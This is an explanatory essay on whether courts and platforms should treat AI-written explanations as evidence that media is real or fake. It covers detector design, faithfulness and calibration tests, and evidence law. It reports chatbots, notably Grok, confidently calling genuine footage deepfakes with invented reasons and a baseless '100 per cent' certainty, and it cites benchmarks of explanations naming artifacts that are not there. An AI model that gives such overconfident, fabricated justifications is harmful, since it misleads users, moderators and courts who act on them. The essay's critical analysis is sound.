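# Should courts and platforms accept AI-written explanations as evidence of media authenticity?

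## What an AI-written explanation of authenticity is and who relies on it

An AI-written explanation of authenticity is text in which an AI model gives reasons why a photograph, video or sound recording is genuine or fake. Programs that sort genuine media from fakes, called detectors, are older than these explanations. A plain detector returns only a label and a probability. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok will write reasons for anyone who shows them a clip, and researchers build specialised systems that do the same for faces. Most of the worry concerns deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings that somebody has fabricated or altered with AI.

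A case from March 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. In response to online rumours that Iran had killed him, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted a video to X of himself buying coffee in a Jerusalem café. X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about the clip. One reply, reproduced by NDTV, began "Yes, 100 per cent sure-it's an advanced AI deepfake" and gave these reasons: a prime minister would not chat about secret operations in a public café, no such event "exists or was reported anywhere", and the original post had flagged the clip as unreleased AI technology. Another reply, quoted in Free Press Journal, gave different reasons, including "orange face lighting artifacts" and the lack of visible security.

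The video was real. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in the clip to a September 2025 video of the same room. GetReal Security, a detection company that the Berkeley professor Hany Farid cofounded, examined the audio and video and found no sign of AI.

### Verdict, score and reasons

Grok's first reply combines a verdict (deepfake), a score (100 per cent) and a set of stated reasons, each of which can be wrong independently of the others. The clip may well show no security guards, but the verdict is still false. A correct verdict can also come with reasons that played no part in producing it.

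The "100 per cent" in Grok's reply is a phrase in generated text, and nothing in the reply ties it to a calculation, but readers can mistake it for a measurement. Other users ran the same clip through Hive, a commercial detector, which calculated a 96.9 percent likelihood that it was AI-generated. That was also wrong. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, suggests that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background and set off the detector. Some users took the Hive result as proof that Netanyahu was dead, although Hive had only estimated whether the clip was AI-generated.

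Purpose-built systems keep the parts further apart, and it is worth seeing how. Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026), in *Explaining Without Forgetting*, joined an existing deepfake detector to a language model that also takes in images. Every answer opens with fixed words such as "The image looks". At that point the system reads off the probabilities of the two possible next words and computes

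score = P(fake) / (P(real) + P(fake)).

If "fake" has probability 0.6 and "real" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model then generates one word as its verdict, followed by the explanation, so the score exists before the model has written any reasons. On the team's hardware, the score took about 0.15 seconds and a full explanation about 3.8 seconds.

Systems also differ in how much the language model receives from the detector. Some give it only a general-purpose encoding of the picture, with no forensic signal, and others train a forensic component as part of the whole system. X2-DFD pastes an outside detector's probability into the prompt as text. Apostolidis and his coauthors instead pass on the detector's internal map of the face, location by location. If the detector passes on only a number, the language model has no access to what the detector reacted to, and any reasons it writes must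 come from somewhere else.

### The content of a file and its history

An examiner can inspect a file's content for traces of fabrication in the pixels or sound, as Hive and GetReal did, or trace its provenance, meaning which device made it, when, and what has happened to it since. Grok's replies mixed the two without distinguishing them. Its claim about orange lighting concerned content, while its remark about the original post concerned provenance. Its point about the missing security guards fit neither category because it was a guess about how prime ministers behave. Much of the evidence that settled the matter came from other pictures of the same visit and the same room, not from the file itself.

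A provenance record is any information about where a file came from and how it changed, such as a phone's logs or the metadata stored with a photo. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, developed a signed provenance record called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program records the device, the time and the edits, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs all of this with a secret key. Other people can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file still matches the fingerprint. If someone alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the check fails.

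A valid signature does not prove that the scene in a photo was real. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, notes that someone can photograph an AI image on a monitor and the device will record it as a new, genuine-looking photo. His article appears in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules of the US federal courts.

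A watermark is a mark that the company running an AI generator adds to whatever the generator makes, either a visible logo or a faint pattern that only software can find. OpenAI's video generator Sora used a small logo that moved around the frame, and other companies soon offered free tools to remove it. NewsGuard tested three chatbots on 20 Sora videos, with and without the logo. Grok failed to identify 30 percent of the marked videos as AI-generated, and 95 percent of the unmarked ones. In most of the tests on marked videos, the chatbots cited the logo as evidence, which means much of their apparent ability to detect fakes depended on recognizing the logo.

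Most disputed files carry neither an AI watermark nor Content Credentials. A genuine phone video has no AI watermark because no generator made it. It usually has no Content Credentials either, since the scheme works only if cameras, phones, editing programs and platforms all support it. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts, but Daniel writes that the vast majority of photos submitted as evidence carry no provenance data. A fake whose maker stripped the watermark also lacks both marks. An examiner therefore learns very little from their absence and has to rely on inspecting the content, with or without a written explanation. Daniel would rather have the phone, where he can see the disputed photo in its camera roll among thousands of others and check whether the file records and timestamps fit.

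### How the text reaches a decision-maker

The most orderly way for an AI-written explanation to reach a court is through an expert. A forensic examiner uses a detector, reads its output, forms an opinion and answers questions about it under oath. *86% fake*, an article from the law firm Kennedys, warns that a proprietary detector with a confidence score and no audit trail may be challenged under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The expert's own writing can also contain AI text. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which the expert had used ChatGPT to help create the report.

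A party or a police officer may instead offer the text without an expert. According to the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no American evidence rule squarely stops a victim or an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. "Gemini told me the video is fake" would be the same sort of testimony. It is a machine opinion, a conclusion from software that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and no witness can explain how the software reached it.

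Platforms are a third setting for these explanations. Apostolidis and his coauthors list content moderation, along with journalism and digital forensics, as a use for verdicts that come with explanations, because people need to know why a video was judged manipulated before they act on it. A moderator might read the explanation and then label the post or take it down. The person who uploaded it may see only the label, and no judge reviews the decision before it takes effect, though some laws impose duties on the platform.

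Some users ask a chatbot directly, with no check beyond their own judgement. After the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, a widely shared video showed a bystander wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. News organisations and the authorities in Sydney verified it. Grok's answer, printed in full in EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, described it as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park and added that it "may be staged". In March 2026 Grok also labelled a real photo of a fire in Glasgow as AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content. More than one produced misinformation, even on subjects Full Fact had already written about (Full Fact, 2026).

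A chatbot's reasons may also come from someone else. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) followed Grok's replies about one disputed video before and after X displayed a community note, a correction written by X users, beneath it. Afterwards Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, though some of its other replies still treated the footage as real. Anyone who counted the note and those 67 replies as separate confirmations would have counted the same judgement repeatedly.

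The routes also overlap, because text generated for one user can become the basis for mass complaints to a platform, or an exhibit in court. In March 2026 an X user posted "heatmaps" of Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a strike in Tehran, together with outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed that the pictures were very likely all AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the heatmaps were apparently fabricated, and that a second photographer had shot the same scene seconds later from another position.

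### The legal vocabulary

In court, the proponent offers an item of evidence and the opponent resists it. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the item at all. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides weight, which is how much the item counts once admitted. Authentication is the step in which the proponent shows that an item is what the proponent says it is.

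US federal courts apply two standards of proof when deciding whether to admit evidence. For authentication under Rule 901(a), the judge does not weigh credibility and asks only whether the proponent has offered enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. For most other questions of admissibility, including whether an expert's method is reliable under Rule 702, the judge must personally find the point more likely true than not.

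*State v. Amyda*, a 2026 decision of the Iowa Supreme Court under Iowa's own evidence rules, shows how little the first standard can require. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her as she slept, and police never recovered the device that made it. The court found it enough that she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. New York's highest court leaned the other way that year, rejecting videos in *Matter of M.S.* by four votes to three. The majority thought that matching familiar details had become a more suspect method, since fabricators build on real rooms and real people.

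An AI-written explanation raises questions of authentication and reliability, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a defendant prints out a chatbot's paragraph and offers it as proof that a video is fake. To authenticate the printout, the defendant only has to show that the chatbot produced it, and testimony from a witness who saw the screen will probably be enough. Reliability concerns whether the chatbot can tell a fake video from a genuine one. If an expert testifies, a federal judge would test reliability using the Daubert factors, a set of questions about the expert's method. Without an expert, the court faces the gap Bellin identified. A judge deciding a preliminary question may also consider the explanation even if the jury never sees it, because Rule 104(a) exempts such decisions from the evidence rules, except those on privilege.

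*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes material everyone knows is AI output from material someone suspects is a deepfake. A dispute over an AI-written explanation can put both before the same judge when a party uses text that is openly AI-written to challenge a video that may be AI-generated.

### The liar's dividend

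The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake because everybody knows that fakes exist. Courts had seen few reported attempts to use this advantage as late as October, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), and a Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog post found the rulings "staggeringly inconsistent". In *Huang v. Tesla*, one of the post's examples, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about Autopilot's safety was genuine, and the judge had little patience with the suggestion that it might be a deepfake.

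Bare suggestions like that one are fairly easy to reject. Amyda's lawyer lost because he had nothing about the specific video. A chatbot will write a paragraph about a specific video within seconds, whether or not anything is wrong with the video. anlen and Alimardani describe the same shift online, from people who merely call an image AI to people who attach what looks like scientific proof. If a court treats such a paragraph as evidence of fabrication, every opponent can get that evidence for free. Ignoring machine analysis altogether is also risky, because real fabrications do reach the justice system. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a Florida woman who spent two days in jail over text messages that her ex-boyfriend had allegedly fabricated with AI.

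Whether to accept AI-written explanations therefore depends on what they are accepted as, what decision is at stake, and under what conditions. An explanation could stand alone as an opinion that a video is fake, form part of what a human expert relied on, or only direct someone to a detail worth checking. A judge who grants a hearing on a deepfake claim may lose an afternoon, a moderator who removes real war footage may keep people from seeing it while it still matters, and a jury may send someone to prison. The main conditions are what the proponent must disclose about how the system produced the text and how often it errs, and what chance the other side gets to test it. Grok's reply about the café deserved no weight as an opinion, since it was false and nothing supported its figure of 100 per cent. It could still have served as a lead, because a person could have checked in about a minute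 its claim that the original post described the clip as unreleased AI technology.

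## Checking whether the explanation reflects how the verdict was reached

Someone who reads "fake, because the shadow under the chin is wrong" will usually assume that the shadow made the software call the picture fake. But the software may have reacted to something else, and a language model may have added the shadow afterwards because people often mention shadows when they explain why a picture is fake. The text would read the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a judge or examiner has to know how the system produces its text, and then someone has to test it.

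### Four ways to produce the text

Every system of this kind ends in a language model that accepts both images and text. An encoder network converts the picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process, and the model then generates its answer one word at a time. Systems differ in what else the language model receives, and Apostolidis and colleagues sort the published ones into four designs.

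In the simplest design, a general-purpose encoder is the only source of information about the picture. These encoders learn mostly from ordinary captioned images, so they capture content such as a man, a café or a coffee cup much better than the faint pixel patterns that an image generator leaves behind. In an early study that prompted GPT-4V and Gemini this way, the models relied mostly on the meaning of the scene, and their answers were quite sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The language model produces both the verdict and the reasons, with no separate detector whose reasons the text could report. Nothing in the design forces the stated reasons to match the calculation that led to the verdict.

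Other developers build and train a forensic module as part of the system. M2F2-Det, for example, has its own deepfake encoder, but it condenses that encoder's output into a single list of numbers before passing it to the language model. The language model therefore receives real forensic information but no record of which part of the face it came from. If the explanation mentions the left eye, that location must come from the ordinary image encoding.

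A further weakness of X2-DFD, which passes on only an outside detector's probability as text, is that this number matters most where the language model has the least basis for describing what is wrong. The method first tests which signs of forgery the model already recognises and trains it on explanations that GPT-4o wrote around those signs. It then adds outside detectors to cover the signs the model recognises poorly.

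The design from Apostolidis and his coauthors gives the language model the most information from the detector. The detector's settings stay fixed while the other parts train. A small adapter converts the detector's internal map into 64 to 144 inputs, one for each location on the face, so the language model can in principle connect the word "nose" with the detector's response at the nose.

The system still has to learn what to write from people. Its last training stage uses 14,782 questions and answers about faces, in which human annotators described what looked real or fake to them, not how a detector works. For one fake face, an annotator wrote that the nose lacked pores and fine lines. The system also judged the nose fake but gave as its reason that the nose looked curved, and neither explanation shows what the detector responded to.

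The verdicts do follow the detector. On face videos from collections that the systems had not trained on, three versions gave the same verdict as their detectors 88 to 99 percent of the time and repeated 82 to 98 percent of the detectors' mistakes. A lawyer should therefore not present a detector and the language model attached to it as two separate opinions. The agreement also depends on training. When the team trained the system around a fourth detector using a different kind of data from the detector's own, the two verdicts matched on only 38 percent of the videos in one collection. Text from that version would often explain a verdict that the detector never reached. Apostolidis and his coauthors acknowledge that agreement on verdicts does not establish that the wording reflects the detector's evidence.

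### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation is faithful only if it names what drove the verdict. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can be unfaithful. It can mention an artifact, meaning a visible trace of fabrication, that is absent from the image, or one that is present but played no part in the decision. Anyone with the image can look for the artifact, but even an expert can't tell by looking whether it affected the software's decision.

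A faithful explanation can sound absurd. Detectors sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating fakes with a certain subject or file format, and a truthful explanation would then be "fake, because of the file format". Few readers would find that convincing, and they would be right, because a detector's reliance on file format is a good reason to reject its verdict. An implausible but faithful explanation may therefore be the software's most useful output for the party challenging the evidence.

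Babic and Cohen (2023) make a broader complaint about algorithms that explain an AI decision after the fact, calling them "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to policymakers who want transparency. They suggest interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, as an alternative, but acknowledge that these can be less accurate. Their complaint seems to apply at least as strongly when a language model writes the reasons for a number that a different program calculated.

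### Whether the cited detail is in the picture

The largest recent test of explanations is a competition at the 2026 ACM Multimedia conference, described in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026). Entrants received 560,000 labelled images for training and validation, and the organisers ranked the entrants on 200,000 hidden images, 90,000 real and 110,000 fake. For each image, a system had to give a verdict, a detailed explanation for technical users and a simple one for everyone else.

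The organisers scored the detailed explanations partly on how closely their meaning resembled a reference explanation. Resemblance is a weak test, because an explanation can use nearly the right words about the wrong object. So the organisers also used a language model to extract the objects and the claims of visual evidence from each detailed explanation and compare them with the reference. Explanations scored lower if they made claims that the reference did not support or left out claims that were in the reference.

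The five finalists scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 on detection but between 0.34 and 0.42 on visual evidence. Their explanations were very easy to read, with readability scores of 0.93 to 0.98, and all five were about equally close to the references in meaning, at roughly 0.70. The team with the best detection score came second overall because its explanations were weaker, while the team with the worst detection score had the second-best evidence score. Narang and colleagues conclude that detection and explanation are distinct capabilities. Feeding the detector's internal features to the language model did not guarantee good visual evidence, since a team that did so had the lowest evidence score of the five.

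The winner's overall score of 0.76 averages a detection score of 0.94 with an explanation score of 0.58, so a vendor could quote it without mentioning that the evidence part was 0.42. The evidence scores are somewhat rough, because they depend on a language model's reading and penalise valid observations that the reference omits. They also compare the text with the picture and not with the detector, so even a perfect score would not show whether the explanation reflected how the detector reached its verdict.

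The TriDF benchmark gives a more direct count of invented details because people marked the artifacts in its images beforehand. The table combines figures from Zhang and colleagues with figures from *Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026). "Unmarked" means the text mentioned an artifact the annotators had not recorded. Annotators miss things, so a few of these may be real.

| System | Marked artifacts that the text mentioned | Mentioned artifacts that were unmarked | Explanations with at least one unmarked artifact |
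|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 70% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 56% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 72% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26% | 81% | 99.9% |
| SIDA-7B (built for forensics) | 9% | 86% | 99.0% |
| EviDet (built for forensics) | 39% | 54% | 84.0% |

The three commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these rows are a poor guide to today's chatbots. But EviDet dates from 2026, and more than half of the artifacts in its explanations were still unmarked.

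Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the invention by changing the order of work. Their method compares a model's attention on the original picture with its attention on a blurred copy to find the regions where fine detail matters to the model. The model then examines each region separately before giving a verdict on the whole image. For one open model, InternVL-3.5-8B, the share of unmarked artifacts fell from 97 to 64 percent. Other models improved partly by mentioning less. With MiMo-VL-7B, the share of explanations containing an invention dropped from 87 to 73 percent, but the share of marked artifacts that it mentioned also dropped, from 23 to 11 percent. Inspecting the regions first allows them to influence the verdict but doesn't prove that they did.

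Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* that explainable detectors often describe lighting or colour when the real fault lies in geometry, texture or physical plausibility. They connect this with a known tendency of such models to give the usual answer instead of what the picture shows, such as four legs for a cow pictured with three. "Inconsistent lighting" is a safe description of almost any suspicious picture, so an examiner who reads it should ask which light and which surface.

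Kuckreja and colleagues also trained a model to grade explanations, starting from fake images on which six annotators had drawn boxes around the faults. On a small set of explanation pairs where human judges agreed on the better one, the model matched their choice 98.9 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues object that the grader measures mainly what people find plausible, because it uses only the image and the explanation and has no information about the detector. This seems right. A high grade is some evidence that the cited fault is visible, but not that the detector used it.

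Speech is harder to check because a listener cannot point at a sound. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used recordings that were fake only in certain stretches, whose exact times were known. They asked a language model that accepts audio to identify and explain the suspicious interval. Given only the recording, the model identified an interval wholly inside a faked stretch just 4.9 percent of the time. This rose to 49.2 percent when the model also received attribution evidence from one detector, meaning calculations of which moments and frequencies had influenced that detector.

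This measure penalizes long guesses but not tiny ones. If the fake part runs from 2.0 to 2.6 seconds, an answer of "1.0 to 4.0" fails even though it covers all of it, while "2.2 to 2.3" passes. One attribution method reached 81 percent partly by naming very narrow intervals, so an examiner should also ask how much the named interval overlaps the fake part.

Evidence from three detectors did worse than evidence from one, at 29.5 percent. Yet the twenty people who rated the explanations found the three-detector version the most specific and most often picked it as the best. They judged by ear and evidently rewarded detail.

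### Hiding a region and running the detector again

Testing whether a detail influenced the verdict requires changing the detail and seeing whether the verdict changes. EviDet has such a test built in. The detector divides an image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, calculates features for each patch, and scores each patch from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports a verdict of fake. These scores form an evidence map, which the detector uses in reaching its verdict.

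The test runs the final step twice more, once with only the patches that rank highest on the map (the "keep" run) and once with only the remaining patches (the "drop" run). If the map shows the real grounds for the verdict, the probability of fake should hardly change in the keep run and fall sharply in the drop run.

Keeping only the highlighted patches lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.065 on average, and dropping them lowered it by 0.788, roughly as expected. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on random patches. Keeping only random patches lowered the probability by a similar 0.062, so the keep test alone would have proved nothing here, but dropping them lowered it by only 0.054. Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps for image classifiers, did poorly on the same detector. Keeping only the patches it highlighted lowered the probability by 0.263, and dropping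 them lowered it by 0.176. So even a genuine heatmap attached to a report doesn't prove what the detector relied on.

However, EviDet's training penalised the detector whenever it failed this test. In a version trained without the penalty, removing the top 20 percent of patches still lowered the probability by 0.404, so the map did point at patches that mattered. But keeping only those patches lowered it by 0.553, while keeping a random 20 percent did not lower it. The impressive averages come from a detector trained to pass the test, so a vendor of some other detector cannot cite them as evidence for its own.

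For a court, it is more useful that an examiner can repeat the test on a single image. Zhang and colleagues did so for every test image that the detector called fake, counting a drop run as passed if the probability fell by at least 0.1. About 94 percent of the wholly generated images and 93 percent of the partly altered ones passed both runs. In the rest, the map did not account for the verdict, and the person offering the evidence ought to know whether the exhibit is one of those cases.

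The test concerns the map, and the words are a further step away. To tie them together, EviDet calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map and once with the map blanked out, and favours words that the map makes more likely. In its standard setting this amounts to ranking each word by

(probability with the map)² / (probability without it).

Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 both with and without the map. Its ranking score is 0.30. If "boundary" has a probability of 0.20 with the map and 0.05 without it, its score is 0.80, so the specific word ranks above the stock one. This step cut the share of unmarked artifacts from 73 to 54 percent.

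The explanations were still sometimes wrong. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues show, someone had altered a stop sign in a street scene. The detector correctly called the image altered, and the map was brightest on the sign, but the text said the alteration extended down the post and onto two unaltered pedestrians. In another, the detector classified a generated camping scene as real, and the text described the shadows as natural.

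Hiding part of an image or recording can itself change a detector's output. If an examiner pastes a grey box over a face, the detector may react to the edges of the box. EviDet avoids this by suppressing the features calculated from a region and leaving its pixels alone, but its encoder has already mixed information between patches, so some of the hidden region's information can remain in other patches. Silencing part of a recording adds digital artifacts that can push a detector towards "fake". Li and colleagues instead changed the loudness of the named region by 1 percent and measured how far the detector's output moved, relative to the region's size. The output was about 22 times as sensitive to regions named with the help of one detector's evidence as to those named from the recording alone.

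### A worked example

In an invented example, a detector gives a portrait a score of 0.94 for fake, and the accompanying text attributes this to an unnatural shadow under the chin. An examiner hides the chin and runs the detector again, and the score is 0.93. When the examiner restores the chin and hides the background, the score falls to 0.41.

The shadow explanation is plausible but, on these numbers, unfaithful. Hiding the chin lowered the score by 0.01, while hiding the background lowered it by 0.53, enough to change the verdict to "real" if the cut-off is 0.5. If the chin and the background were each sufficient for the original verdict, hiding either one would change little. That would explain the small drop from hiding the chin, but not the large drop from hiding the background. The chin was fully visible when the score fell to 0.41, so it was not enough to sustain the verdict by itself.

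Before relying on this result, the examiner should hide a random area as large as the background, since a background usually takes up far more of a portrait than a chin. If the score falls just as far, the result reflects how much of the picture was hidden. It would also be sensible to hide the regions in more than one way, such as blurring them and filling them with a neutral colour, and check that the scores agree.

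Suppose instead that hiding the chin had lowered the score to 0.20. That would show that something in the chin region mattered, but not that it was the shadow, because hiding the chin also hides its skin texture and the edge where someone might have blended in another face. Changing only the shadow would test the claim more directly, but the edit itself might affect the score.

The test also doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. A detector can consistently rely on a background that a harmless filter has blurred and still be wrong, which is what NewsGuard's auditors suspected when Hive misjudged the clip of Netanyahu in the café. The picture in the example may be a fake, and the shadow may really be odd. A human expert can testify about the shadow as an observation, but nobody can fairly tell a jury that the software scored the picture 0.94 because of the shadow.

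Verdicts of "real" are harder to test in this way. A picture that the detector passes has no incriminating region to cover, and EviDet is trained to keep its map blank for real images. Li and colleagues compare explaining why audio is genuine to proving innocence, since the explanation must rest on the absence of anything suspicious. A statement such as "the voice has natural breathiness" may also be true of a good fake.

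Ordinary chatbots are harder to check because they don't return a calculated score. With a commercial detector that does, an outsider can at least upload masked copies and compare the results. A small shift like the one from 0.94 to 0.93 would be invisible in a chatbot's answer.

### What a court would need from the explanation

In a 2025 article excerpted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May 2026 agenda book, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney propose three requirements for an explanation in court. It must reasonably represent what the system did to produce the output (fidelity), make sense to the person receiving it (understandability), and have enough detail to justify the output for the question at hand (sufficiency).

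The chin explanation is dangerous because it is easy to understand. It fails on fidelity because the score hardly depended on the chin. It also fails on sufficiency, because no description of the shadow, however detailed, can justify a score that isn't based on it.

Replacing the text with "the score depends mainly on the background" would make the explanation faithful, at least roughly. But a juror would reasonably ask what is wrong with the background, and the hiding test can't show that. For the explanation to be sufficient as well, someone would have to find out whether the score depended on the blur, the compression or a genuine trace of fabrication, and explain why that feature separates fakes from real photographs. Feigenson and Carney think that attempts to explain how a generative model reached a particular result will probably fall short on fidelity and perhaps on sufficiency, leaving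 the analytical gap between data and opinion that the US Supreme Court has said can justify exclusion.

A similar problem arises in European law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) examines fields including fiduciary duties, data protection and product liability, mainly under European and partly under German law. It finds that each field needs different properties from an explanation and that current methods do not fully meet any field's needs. Fidelity is among their main weaknesses.

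In the same agenda book, Rewald and Simon suggest a less demanding standard in an article on evidence in international courts. They accept that full transparency is often impossible and propose asking whether a tool is "explainable-enough", meaning that an audit trail lets others reproduce the method as far as the technology allows. For the portrait, the trail would include the original file, the detector version, the prompt, the complete text, and every masked copy with its score. An opponent could then repeat the chin test in an afternoon. Without the masked copies or access to the detector, the opponent could only argue about the shadows.

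Feigenson and Carney also allow satisfactory testing to stand in for a full explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed account of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights without such an account. By this comparison, a detector with a good record and no written reasons is preferable to one with fluent reasons and no record. When they wrote, Feigenson and Carney knew of no tests on generative models that would satisfy the Daubert factors. Without credible data showing an acceptable error rate, Feigenson and Carney would probably exclude such a model's output from evidence, whether or not anyone could explain it.

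## Measuring and disclosing the error rate

Feigenson and Carney would accept a low error rate in place of a full explanation. Software that also writes reasons has two error rates, one for its verdicts and one for the statements in its explanations. A low rate for one is weak evidence that the other is low.

### Counting wrong statements

A tester needs files of known origin to measure verdict errors. Measuring statement errors also requires someone to split each explanation into checkable statements and mark each one against the file. Trained annotators don't always agree on these marks. The six who marked faults in fake images for Kuckreja and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good, but the remaining disagreement limits how precise a statement error rate can be.

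The error rate also depends on the unit of counting. On the TriDF benchmark, GPT-5's rate of unmarked artifacts was 70 percent by artifact and 96.5 percent by explanation, so a vendor could quote whichever figure looks better. Longer explanations have more chances to contain an error. If each statement independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a five-statement explanation has only a 59 percent chance of being entirely correct (0.9⁵).

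Asking for structured findings does not remove the problem. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to judge real and generated videos of wars, disasters and other crises. In one setting, the chatbots had to score five aspects of each video separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all five aspects the same score in 55 percent of its answers, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, did so in 99.7 percent. Five identical scores may represent only one finding, even though the reader sees five.

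### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine items. Its false-negative rate is 10 percent, because it misses one fake in ten, and its false-positive rate is 5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the chance of a flag on a fake divided by the chance of a flag on a genuine item:

0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

So a flag is 18 times more likely if the item is fake than if it is genuine. The probability that a flagged item is fake also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items examined. People easily hear the ratio as "almost certainly fake", or the 5 percent as "95 percent sure", but neither conclusion follows from the error rates alone.

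If 100 of 1,000 disputed videos are fake, the detector flags 90 of the fakes and 45 (5 percent) of the 900 genuine videos. Of these 135 flags, 90 are correct, or two in three. Odds give the same result. Before the test, the odds that a video is fake are 1 to 9. A fake is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine video (90 percent versus 5 percent), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

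The detector can stay exactly as it is while the value of its flag changes a great deal:

| Fakes among 1,000 disputed videos | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A verdict of "genuine" also has a likelihood ratio. This detector passes 10 percent of fakes and 95 percent of genuine items, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. In the pool with 100 fakes, it passes 865 videos, 10 of which are fake. A pass from this detector is strong evidence of authenticity because it misses few fakes, but most of the detectors in the field tests below miss far more.

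Nobody knows the base rate in court, meaning the share of disputed media that is fake. International Business Times UK reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a challenge to alleged deepfake evidence, but that figure doesn't count how many of the challenged items were fake. If the liar's dividend leads more litigants to call genuine videos fake, the share of fakes among disputed videos falls, and a video that a detector flags is less likely to be fake, even though the software has not changed.

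An examiner who testifies that "there is a two in three chance this is fake" has assumed a base rate, probably without saying so. It is better to report the likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to the judge or jury, who have heard about the phone, the witnesses and the motive. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) takes this approach, with the examiner reporting the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the base rate. A value of zero favours neither hypothesis, and log 3 means the evidence is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

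### Why "86% likely fake" need not mean an 86 percent chance

A detector gives each file a score between 0 and 1, but the score is a reliable probability only if it is calibrated. For example, 86 percent of the files that score 0.86 should be fake. To check this, a tester groups files of known origin by score and compares each group's average score with its share of fakes. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the two across the groups.

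A detector's confidence scores are least reliable on the forgeries it struggles to identify, which is where a court would need them. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three detectors trained on face swaps against a range of forgery methods. The worse a detector was at separating real from fake on a given method, the worse its calibration, with correlations between detection performance and calibration error of -0.95 to -0.98. A correction fitted on labelled examples from the same method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.008 and 0.06. But on the main detector, a correction fitted on familiar material failed on unseen methods, and it failed worst where the detector was weakest. An examiner with a disputed file seldom knows which generator made it, if any did, and so cannot choose the right examples. The heatmaps were also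 less faithful where detection was weak, so the explanation tends to be unreliable when the score is.

Testers can also measure calibration incorrectly. An earlier version of Biswas's study reported poor calibration even after the correction, but this result came from a flaw in how the standard calculation handled files with tied scores.

Even perfect calibration holds only for a particular base rate. Suppose a vendor calibrates its detector on a collection that is half fake, and a video scores 0.86. In that collection, the odds that the video is fake are 0.86 to 0.14, or about 6.1 to 1. Because the starting odds were even, 6.1 is also the likelihood ratio for that score. In a pool where one item in ten is fake, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the same score gives odds of 6.1 to 9, or about a 41 percent chance that the video is fake.

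An examiner needs to convert a score before using it. One method in the speech paper multiplies the score by one constant and adds another to get the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The constants come from a calibration set, so a badly chosen set gives a precise but wrong ratio. The method also gives scores of 0.51 and 0.99 different weight, whereas a verdict of "fake" treats them alike.

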